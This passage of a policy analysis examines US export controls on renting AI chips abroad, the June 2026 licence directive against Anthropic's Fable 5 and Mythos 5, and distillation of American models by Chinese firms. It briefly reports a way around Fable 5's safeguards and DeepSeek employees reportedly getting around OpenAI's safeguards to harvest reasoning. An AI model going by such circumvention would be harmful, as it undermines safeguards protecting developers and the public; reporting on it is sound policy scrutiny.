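BIS also refers to "direct or indirect access", and to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. The Hangzhou company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a reseller. On a natural reading, it cannot avoid the rule by paying a Malaysian firm to train a model for it either.

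An exporter needs the licence only if, at the time of the transaction, it knows or has reason to know of the forbidden use. BIS expects exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. An exporter that sells 5,000 B200s to a new company in Johor with no local customers and a Chinese sales team would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to know.

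The rule also covers changes in use after delivery. A Malaysian operator might buy servers in 2027 to serve Malaysian banks, then lose the banks as customers and rent the machines to the Hangzhou company. The new use can count as an in-country transfer even though no chip has moved, and section 744.24 requires a licence for this transfer if the rental is large enough. The operator must get the licence even if it bought the machines second-hand and never dealt with the American exporter.

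BIS regulates renting by controlling where the chips may go and what their owner may use them for, but it doesn't treat renting as an export and leaves the service itself outside the EAR. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it. The distinction between controlling the chips and controlling the service makes little practical difference to a Malaysian operator, which needs permission either way. It matters a good deal in the United States, where BIS has no export or foreign transfer to license if the chips never leave the country.

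Officials review licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban large rentals outright. BIS has published no standard for deciding which Chinese customers are acceptable. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese shopping site can rent thousands of chips abroad for its recommender without its provider needing a licence, as long as the site uses them for nothing else that the rule covers.

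Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". A pending application is not enough to meet the deadline. Disputed applications can take 90 days or more, so an operator that applies promptly could still be waiting in February with several years left on its contract.

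The penalty is also unusual. BIS says that such an operator may have trouble getting more chips, but not that it will have broken the law. This threat is serious for a company that must replace its processors every few years to stay competitive, but much less so for one that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out.

### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Dividing this threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the equivalent number of chips. Nvidia's brochures often give speeds with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the figure. The EAR use the speed without sparsity.

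The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so the number is the same.

The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3

It takes 334 B200s to exceed the threshold. The B200's TPP is the same whether calculated from 4-bit or 16-bit operations, because the chip's speed halves each time the bit length doubles. The threshold is equivalent to about 95 servers with eight H100s each, or 42 with eight B200s each, and many commercial data centres are much larger.

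All three of the rentals described above are well over it. The table treats INF Tech's Blackwell chips as B200s.

| Customer | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance | 36,000 | 1,296 million | 108 |

Judged by what a company can do with it, BIS's limit of 12,000,000 is very low. It is a seventh of what INF Tech rented, and Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune (adapt) existing frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones.

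DeepSeek's experience suggests that smaller clusters can do more than that. The company reported training V3, a strong model when it came out in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same processing speed but slower connections between chips. The cluster's aggregate TPP was about 32 million, less than half of INF Tech's. DeepSeek reported that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which 757 H800s could complete in about five months.

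A company that stays just below the threshold could therefore still train a model like V3, though not one that competes with the best of late 2026. It could also fine-tune open models and serve a fair number of users. Because BIS set the threshold as a fixed amount of computing power, it becomes less restrictive as developers find ways to do more with that amount. The threshold is low enough for now if BIS wants to keep Chinese companies away from the frontier, but it does much less to deny AI to a military laboratory, which may need only a modest cluster and a good open model to adapt.

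### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule's second control, the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, applies no matter who will rent the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The country rule lets an American cloud company's data centre in Johor receive B200s without a licence, because its parent is American. The centre still needs a licence to rent 334 of them to Tencent under section 744.24, which has no exemption for American owners. A Malaysian-owned centre needs a licence just to receive the chips, even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals.

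The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that it will consider import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries whose governments tolerate evasion, and Entity List designations for the people and companies involved. This puts pressure on host countries, which earn money from these data centres and have had little reason to ask who rents them.

### Splitting a rental to stay below the limit

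Lawyers' main technical concern is whether the 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to each company separately or to several companies combined. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 B200s in the same building, each would use 3.6 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they would use 36 million. BIS's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Law firms' summaries differ in the same way, with Morrison Foerster describing the threshold in terms of companies and Wiley in terms of an entity. A cautious operator will add up its Chinese customers' computing power until BIS clarifies the rule.

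Counting across sites is also difficult. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Tan, writing before the rule, warned that customers could spread a training run over several clusters to hide its size. A Chinese company might rent 333 B200s from each of ten unconnected providers, 3,330 in total, without any provider exceeding the threshold.

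The definition of linked centres partly addresses this objection. The chips that train a large model have to exchange results constantly, so ten separate clusters are much less useful for training than one cluster of the same total size. If the customer connects the clusters well enough to train a single model, they may count as linked data centres. Running a finished model is easier to split up, because each cluster can handle its own users' requests independently. The rule therefore limits training more effectively than use, even though BIS says it is worried about both.

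### Finding out who the customer is

The rule depends on companies knowing their customers, and Tan lists several ways to evade their checks, including shell companies that can hide an owner and virtual private networks that can hide a user's location. The US Government Accountability Office has found that BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware. Most of the checking would therefore fall to cloud providers, which would bear the cost and lose some business. Tan adds that foreign providers might respond by buying Chinese chips, though Chinese suppliers have very few to export now.

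These difficulties are real for a rule about small accounts but less serious at the scale BIS has chosen. At the price per chip that Tencent agreed to pay, 334 B200s would cost nearly $27 million. A provider signing a contract that large usually knows who the customer is and checks that it can pay, so the provider can reasonably ask who owns the customer too. A determined buyer can still use a front company, as smugglers do, but the provider would then be dealing with an unknown firm with a very large budget, which is the kind of warning sign that gives it reason to know.

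The exemption for recommender systems is harder to police because a provider relying on it has to know what its customer runs as well as who the customer is. Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor workloads, partly to protect customers' privacy, although they technically could. A provider that takes a customer's word for it may unknowingly supply computing power for a language model, but inspecting the work will alarm its other customers.

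Nvidia began imposing its own limits before BIS acted. In early November it reportedly told its cloud partners to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). For a large provider, this limit is much looser than the BIS rule. A company with 10,000 B200s could meet it while earning 49 per cent of its revenue from Chinese customers. If those customers used 49 per cent of the chips, they would have about 15 times the amount that triggers the rule.

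### Whether earlier rentals were legal

Morrison Foerster objects most sharply to BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. It calls these assertions "significant but contestable" and advises operators to reassess their enforcement risk. Companies that relied on the advisory opinions want to know whether BIS now thinks they broke the law.

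One source of doubt is the word "for". Even before November, the EAR required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were for a company headquartered in a D:5 country. That clearly covers a server that the Hangzhou company buys for its own office in Singapore, but it is less clear whether it covers one that a Malaysian operator buys and owns, intending to rent it to the Hangzhou company.

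In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters of the existing requirement but left this question unsettled. It added that "bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance does not define a bona fide operator. A company that had built a data centre around a single Chinese tenant therefore could not tell whether it qualified.

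BIS can reply that the November control is "a logical extension of existing controls" and that it has given operators 90 days to comply. But calling the control an extension suggests that the old rules did not already cover all such rentals. Tan, who favours some form of control, described the rentals in May 2026 as "perfectly legal".

The advisory opinions do not settle every case in the operators' favour, because they concern the provision of computing power, while the older licence requirement concerns the shipment of chips. An exporter that sent servers to Malaysia for the sole use of one Chinese company might have breached that requirement even though the rental was lawful. An operator that served many customers and later added a Chinese one has a much better defence.

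### Rentals inside the United States and the question of timing

The rule may push some Chinese customers towards American data centres. Tan argues for closing both loopholes at once, because restricting only foreign rentals encourages Chinese companies to rent in the United States. The Hangzhou company needs a licensed provider to use 400 B200s in Malaysia, but the November rule does not stop it from renting the same number in Virginia.

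So far Chinese companies seem to prefer renting in third countries. Tan thinks the most likely reason is that Washington can collect intelligence more easily from computers in the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government obtain information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so officials could learn something about what Chinese developers are doing from rentals in the United States. Outsiders don't know what the agencies learn, so they can't judge whether it would be worth the computing power those developers gained. American providers are also easier to supervise, and the government can restrict them later if the Remote Access Security Act passes.

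Tan also argues that the government can use cloud controls only once. If it restricts access before Chinese AI becomes a more serious danger, it can no longer threaten to do so later, and it encourages China to develop its own chips sooner. This is a stronger objection to a ban than to the rule that BIS adopted, because case-by-case review lets officials approve rentals when relations with Beijing are good and refuse them when they are not, without changing the regulation. But data centre operators have to sign contracts for five to seven years without knowing how officials will decide the next application.

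## Export controls on AI models

A Chinese company that cannot rent enough chips to train a strong model may be able to use an American model instead. As of December 2026, no published export rule specifically prevents this. For 18 days in June, however, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone.

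### Weights, technology and access

An export rule for AI can cover a model's weights, the model as "technology" under the EAR, or API access. Each kind of rule would affect the hypothetical Hangzhou developer differently.

A control on weights would stop an American company from sending the developer a copy of its model, or from storing one in a foreign data centre where somebody might steal it. Transferring the weights is the most serious kind of transfer, because whoever holds them can run the model indefinitely and strip out its safeguards. The control would not affect the developer's API requests, because the weights stay on the owner's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the control would affect the American company's own foreign employees, since letting them work with the weights can be a deemed export.

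The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. Controlling the model as technology could cover unpublished methods for building the model as well as its weights. On one theory, it could also cover some of the model's answers. If the Hangzhou developer asked for working code to break into a power company's network, the answer might be controlled technology, but a translated menu would not be.

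A control on API access would also stop the menu translation. Of the three controls, only this one would directly hinder distillation, which requires a model's answers but not its weights. It would do nothing about a stolen copy of the model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border through an API as "access to capability rather than possession of technology", while export law has dealt mainly with possession.

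### The Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to control model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule's official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), created a new classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of advanced closed models. It applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

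DeepSeek's V3 gives a sense of the scale. Multiplying its reported chip-hours by the top 8-bit speed of its H800 chips gives:

2,788,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,979 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

Even if every chip had run at full speed throughout, training V3 would have used about a fifth of the threshold amount of computation. Classification 4E091 would therefore not have covered a closed American model trained with the same amount, however good it was.

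BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's basic design, or others can work it out, but new weights require another expensive training run. Thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, so BIS wanted to require a licence for every destination, including allies. The law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* that a licence exception relaxed this requirement for companies headquartered in 18 allied and partner countries and territories.

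According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the rule also included a new foreign direct product rule for 4E091, which could have brought models trained abroad with American technology under US jurisdiction. BIS also told American cloud providers to be wary when a foreign company's US subsidiary wanted an advanced model trained and the weights handed over. This addressed part of the gap left by rentals inside the United States. The Hangzhou company could rent chips in Virginia without an export taking place, but taking the finished weights home would have been an export.

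Open model weights needed no export licence. BIS called this consistent with its general practice, and Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain weights once they are published. The controls would have created no new obstacle for the Chinese military researchers who built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama.

BIS also chose not to add restrictions on API access. It wanted to control where weights were stored so that people everywhere could keep using the models through applications and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions".

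Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, classification 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the November 2026 rule on data centres removed it. BIS did not replace it.

### The Anthropic directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

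At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. BIS uses such letters fairly regularly to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter was much broader, requiring a licence for exports of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the letter.

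Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the US. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office use the models, just as it would have for a customer in Hangzhou.

The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models that night for everyone, including Americans. Even perfect checks on its own account holders would not have been enough, because customers had built the models into their own tools and automated systems, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A foreign employee of an American bank might have been using Fable 5 without an Anthropic account.

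On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

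He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back in general use the next day. His letter, which was seen by Reuters and reported by DW, linked the decision to several undertakings by Anthropic, including one to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's own commitments. Anthropic will let government evaluators test its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, and quickly tell officials about serious ways around those safeguards. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

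Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but refuses harmless requests more often. None of the published commitments concerns Chinese users. When the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with the government on which additional American and foreign partners would get Mythos 5.

### What the government was worried about

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger and the procedure. The company argues that the reported method was narrow and gave users only what they could get from other public models. It says no developer can make a model completely resistant to such methods, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants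 a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

The administration gave its side mostly through David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department centre for testing AI, carries out such assessments. After the dispute, Anthropic reported that researchers from the centre had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

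Concern about Chinese access may have been part of the reason for the controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter, who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the controls.

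This evidence is weak, and the way the dispute ended does not strengthen it. The annex covered the approved organisations' foreign employees, apparently of any nationality, and Anthropic's published commitments were about safeguards and testing. But Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China. Any Chinese group that gained access had presumably hidden its location, which would explain why officials did not settle for a ban on Chinese users.

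Some observers suspected a different motive, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the export control statute, ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the items will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including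 China and Russia.

The first provision suits a new and powerful kind of software fairly well, but the statute requires an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review, because is-informed letters do not need one. That may be a good answer for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it is less convincing for section 4817, where the question is whether a private letter can replace the statutory process at all.

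Section 744.22 has the opposite problem, since it clearly authorises letters but is limited to particular countries' intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk, but calls it "without precedent" to use that risk to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

The Commerce Department could reply that the provision concerns diversion, which can begin anywhere, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Norway. A limit on the final user's country therefore does not necessarily limit the countries for which BIS may require a licence. But the same reasoning would apply to almost anything that people can use over the internet, and it does little to explain why Anthropic should have needed a licence for its own Canadian engineer.

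### Whether API access is an export

Both grounds also require an export of a controllable item. Sending model weights to Hangzhou would qualify, but answering a request from Hangzhou is much less likely to, and BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud services suggest that it would not.

For foreigners inside the United States, the question is whether an API reply "releases" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating a reply as a release would be a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release, because neither necessarily reveals the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user gets answers to questions without seeing the model's weights, source code or design.

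The government could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from compiled object code, which a skilled engineer can do with considerable effort. The EAR nevertheless exempt object code from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction does not count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

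The comparison works only for users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. But an API sends no part of the model's program abroad. Distillation also takes very many requests. The argument might support limiting how many answers one customer can collect, but a Canadian paralegal who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract has not acquired the means to copy the model.

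Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, which treats individual answers as technology. If Fable 5 gives a user information needed to develop controlled hacking software, that information plainly counts as released. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, and most of their answers have nothing to do with controlled items. According to Rozenshtein, the government could use this theory to justify a blanket ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters did not stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters stopped them.

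It is also unclear whether AI models fit the EAR's definition of "technology". The definition mentions "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before the word took on its present meaning. Lutnick did not say which controlled items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were supposed to be necessary for.

Anthropic's defenders also make a weak argument that Fable 5 might fall under the EAR's exemption for published software. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the model might qualify because it was so widely available. But publication normally involves letting people obtain a copy, and Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users could only use the model.

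Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act. Its passage in the House is reasonable evidence that legislators thought BIS lacked power over remote access, but Congress sometimes passes laws to settle doubts about an agency's power.

Outside export law, the government could use IEEPA, the emergency powers statute. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, issued under IEEPA, already cover some cloud-based services. But the statute bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, IEEPA is an even weaker legal basis than the EAR.

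On balance, the critics have the better reading of current law. A licence requirement for weights, or for answers that contain controlled technology, would have a fairly strong legal basis. A requirement for every use of a model would depend on an interpretation of "export" that BIS had rejected for comparable services.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A lawsuit nearly required a court to decide the question. Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., to have the directive set aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA, among other laws. The company also raised the argument about informational materials.

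Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on whether API access is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that companies building on American AI face the same risk of disruption until policymakers set clear rules (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, republished by her firm).

The outcome also shows why such orders are hard to challenge. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill has good reason to negotiate, as Anthropic did, and a customer's lawsuit may become moot once the negotiations succeed. BIS can therefore use the power again without a court having ruled on it.

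### What applies to Chinese users in December 2026

With the June letter withdrawn and 4E091 gone, no published rule requires an American developer to get a licence before it answers the Hangzhou company's requests. General end-use and end-user controls still apply, so an American company could not knowingly send weights to a Chinese weapons laboratory, even though the weights have no classification of their own. It might also need a licence for answers that contain controlled technology.

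The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the November rule as addressing remote access to "chips and servers", although the title of its press release refers to "Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology", which might suggest a control on models. The rule might still affect some API services run from foreign data centres, because it requires a licence for computing power supplied "to or for" Chinese companies. A centre in Malaysia that devoted 334 B200s to answering one Chinese customer's requests would arguably be supplying computing power in this sense. The rule does not cover chips in the United States, so a developer that answers the same requests from Virginia would not need a licence.

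Is-informed letters are private, so BIS may have sent another without outsiders knowing. At the July hearing, according to S&P Global, Kessler said developers were now aware that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting who gets a model. He presented these as a fallback if developers do not follow the executive order on AI that Trump issued on 2 June. Under that order, agencies are to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and help it choose trusted partners for early access.

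Before Lutnick withdrew the Anthropic controls, another developer had followed a similar path. According to Mayer Brown, on 26 June the company released new models only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, at officials' request. This arrangement would have excluded a Chinese customer without the need for an export control.

The Remote Access Security Act would not change this until BIS wrote a rule that covered models. For now, the main barrier between the Hangzhou company and the leading American models is the developers' own ban on Chinese customers.

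### The case for a published control on China

The case for a legal control builds on the November rule. If renting 334 B200s to a Chinese company endangers national security because of the models the company could train, it is inconsistent to leave unlimited use of a better American model unregulated. Companies can also change their own bans as their commercial interests change.

A control limited to companies with Chinese parents would avoid much of the trouble that arose in June. Anthropic could not sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality overnight, but a provider can ask a large business customer where its ultimate parent is based, as data centres now must. Foreign engineers at American companies could keep working. The rule would also fit section 744.22 better, since China is one of the countries it covers.

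Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that private letters are increasingly replacing transparent rules that apply equally to all companies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the capabilities that concern it and list them under 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List. Other developers would then know in advance whether they were affected.

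The first argument against controlling models is that controls would be hard to enforce. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods with serial numbers that inspectors can count. This is a good objection to relying on a licence requirement for weights that someone has already copied. It is less persuasive for an API, because every request goes through the developer's servers and the developer can close the account. Recognising Chinese customers who use a reseller or a false address is harder. A legal requirement would give developers a stronger reason to look for them, but they would still miss some.

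A control may also deny China very little. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) distinguishes two ways of deciding what to restrict. An incremental-risk approach asks whether a model lets an adversary do something it could not do already. A capability-based approach restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. The second is easier to administer, and it lets officials act without waiting for proof that arrives only after a model has spread and cannot be recalled. But nearly every leading model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so a capability-based rule would tend to expand.

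Anthropic's two models show why this choice matters. The company reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could do everything that the reported method had got Fable 5 to do. On an incremental test, denying Chinese customers that ability would achieve almost nothing. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Access to Mythos 5 would help a Chinese intelligence agency a great deal, even though it has the same underlying model as Fable 5.

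This favours a narrow published rule over a general ban or no rule. The rule would cover only models whose dangerous abilities clearly exceed those of anything available for download, and only customers with a parent company in China or another D:5 country. BIS would have to revise the list of covered models often, because open models keep improving. Congress would also need to settle whether BIS may regulate access; otherwise, the first company to contest the rule would have a good chance of winning. Kessler expects more rules on releases of frontier models, but he told the committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

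## Company bans on Chinese customers and the copying of models

American developers keep Chinese customers out mainly through their terms of service, which exclude certain places, owners and uses. Users accept these terms when they open an account, and the developer can close the account of anyone who breaks them. Government officials do not decide who may open an account, so the rules differ from one company to the next.

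### Location, ownership and use

OpenAI offers its API only in countries and territories on a published list, which leaves out China. Many Chinese developers used the API anyway. In June 2024, OpenAI warned them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Google also left mainland China off its list for the Gemini API. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, said in 2024 that eligible customers in China could keep using the models from data centres outside the country. A company that OpenAI had cut off might therefore still get the same models from Microsoft.

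A ban based on location does little to stop a Chinese company from using an office elsewhere, such as in Singapore. Anthropic found that Chinese companies were using its models through foreign subsidiaries, and on 4 September 2025 it added an ownership test. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) bars any organisation whose ownership makes it subject to control from a place where Claude is not available. That includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Anthropic argued that Chinese-controlled companies remain exposed to pressure from Beijing wherever they operate, and could also use Claude to build competing models.

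Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's ban the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had done so the year before, and only Anthropic's ownership test was new.

Suppose the Hangzhou company owns 80 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70 per cent of a software firm in Germany. The Singapore company fails the test at once. For the German firm, multiplying the two shares gives the Hangzhou company's indirect stake:

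0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

The Hangzhou company's indirect stake of 56 per cent also excludes the German firm, even if all the firm's staff and customers are German. If the holding company owned only 60 per cent of the firm, the indirect stake would drop to 48 per cent, although the Hangzhou company would still control both businesses. Anthropic's announcement gives no formula for such a case, but its broader wording about control would probably still exclude the German firm.

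An American start-up in which the Hangzhou company holds 10 per cent could normally keep its account. So could a Chinese engineer at a German-owned company in Berlin, because the test is who controls the organisation. The Commerce Department's short-lived restrictions of June 2026 would have denied that engineer access.

Developers also restrict what customers do with a model's answers. OpenAI's terms limit the use of output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. These terms apply to American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

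Many Chinese users get around the bans through intermediaries and accounts opened under false identities. Developers worry most about users who collect their models' answers in bulk to train competing models.

### What a model can learn from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and discards the bad answers. For each word in the remaining answers, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the student more likely to produce that word. After enough examples, the student can answer similar questions that were not in its training data.

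Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) traces the technique to 2015 work by Google researchers on image and speech recognition. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In the original version, the student model learned from the probabilities that the teacher model gave to every possible answer. A teacher might give a picture a 90 per cent chance of being a dog and a 9 per cent chance of being a wolf, from which the student learns that this dog looks rather like a wolf. API customers usually get only the final text, so developers now mostly use the teacher to generate training data.

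A strong teacher model saves money because good solutions to hard problems are expensive to find. For example, a developer that wants 10,000 correct solutions to difficult programming problems needs about 5 million attempts if its own model succeeds once in 500 tries, but only 20,000 if it uses a teacher that succeeds half the time. The developer can then reuse the solutions without paying for them again, an advantage that a former Alibaba engineer described to Reuters.

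Even a fairly small set of one model's answers can be useful for training another. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

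The teacher model can also generate practice problems or mark the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and training favours the ones that score well, so reliable marking is valuable even if the student is never trained on the teacher's own answers.

But the student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, design or training methods, and it learns little about subjects that nobody asked the teacher about. It also has to be quite capable to begin with, and its developer still has to buy or rent the chips to train it. Toner concludes that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. The White House also conceded in an April 2026 memo that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage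 to steal US AI technology*.

### The accusations

OpenAI began complaining about DeepSeek soon after the Chinese company released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. It told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's safeguards to extract reasoning, and that R1 had "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" consistent with OpenAI's models. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models in a memo to the committee on 12 February 2026. According to The News, OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

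Similar phrasing is weak evidence by itself, because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and any model trained on the web will absorb some of it. DeepSeek's researchers gave roughly this explanation to the reviewers of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. They said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had probably absorbed AI-generated text from the internet. OpenAI's claim about the behaviour of particular accounts is more serious, and training on web text cannot explain it. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the February memo.

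Eleven days after that memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures for three Chinese companies. An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Writing code and using software tools with little supervision |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
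| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |

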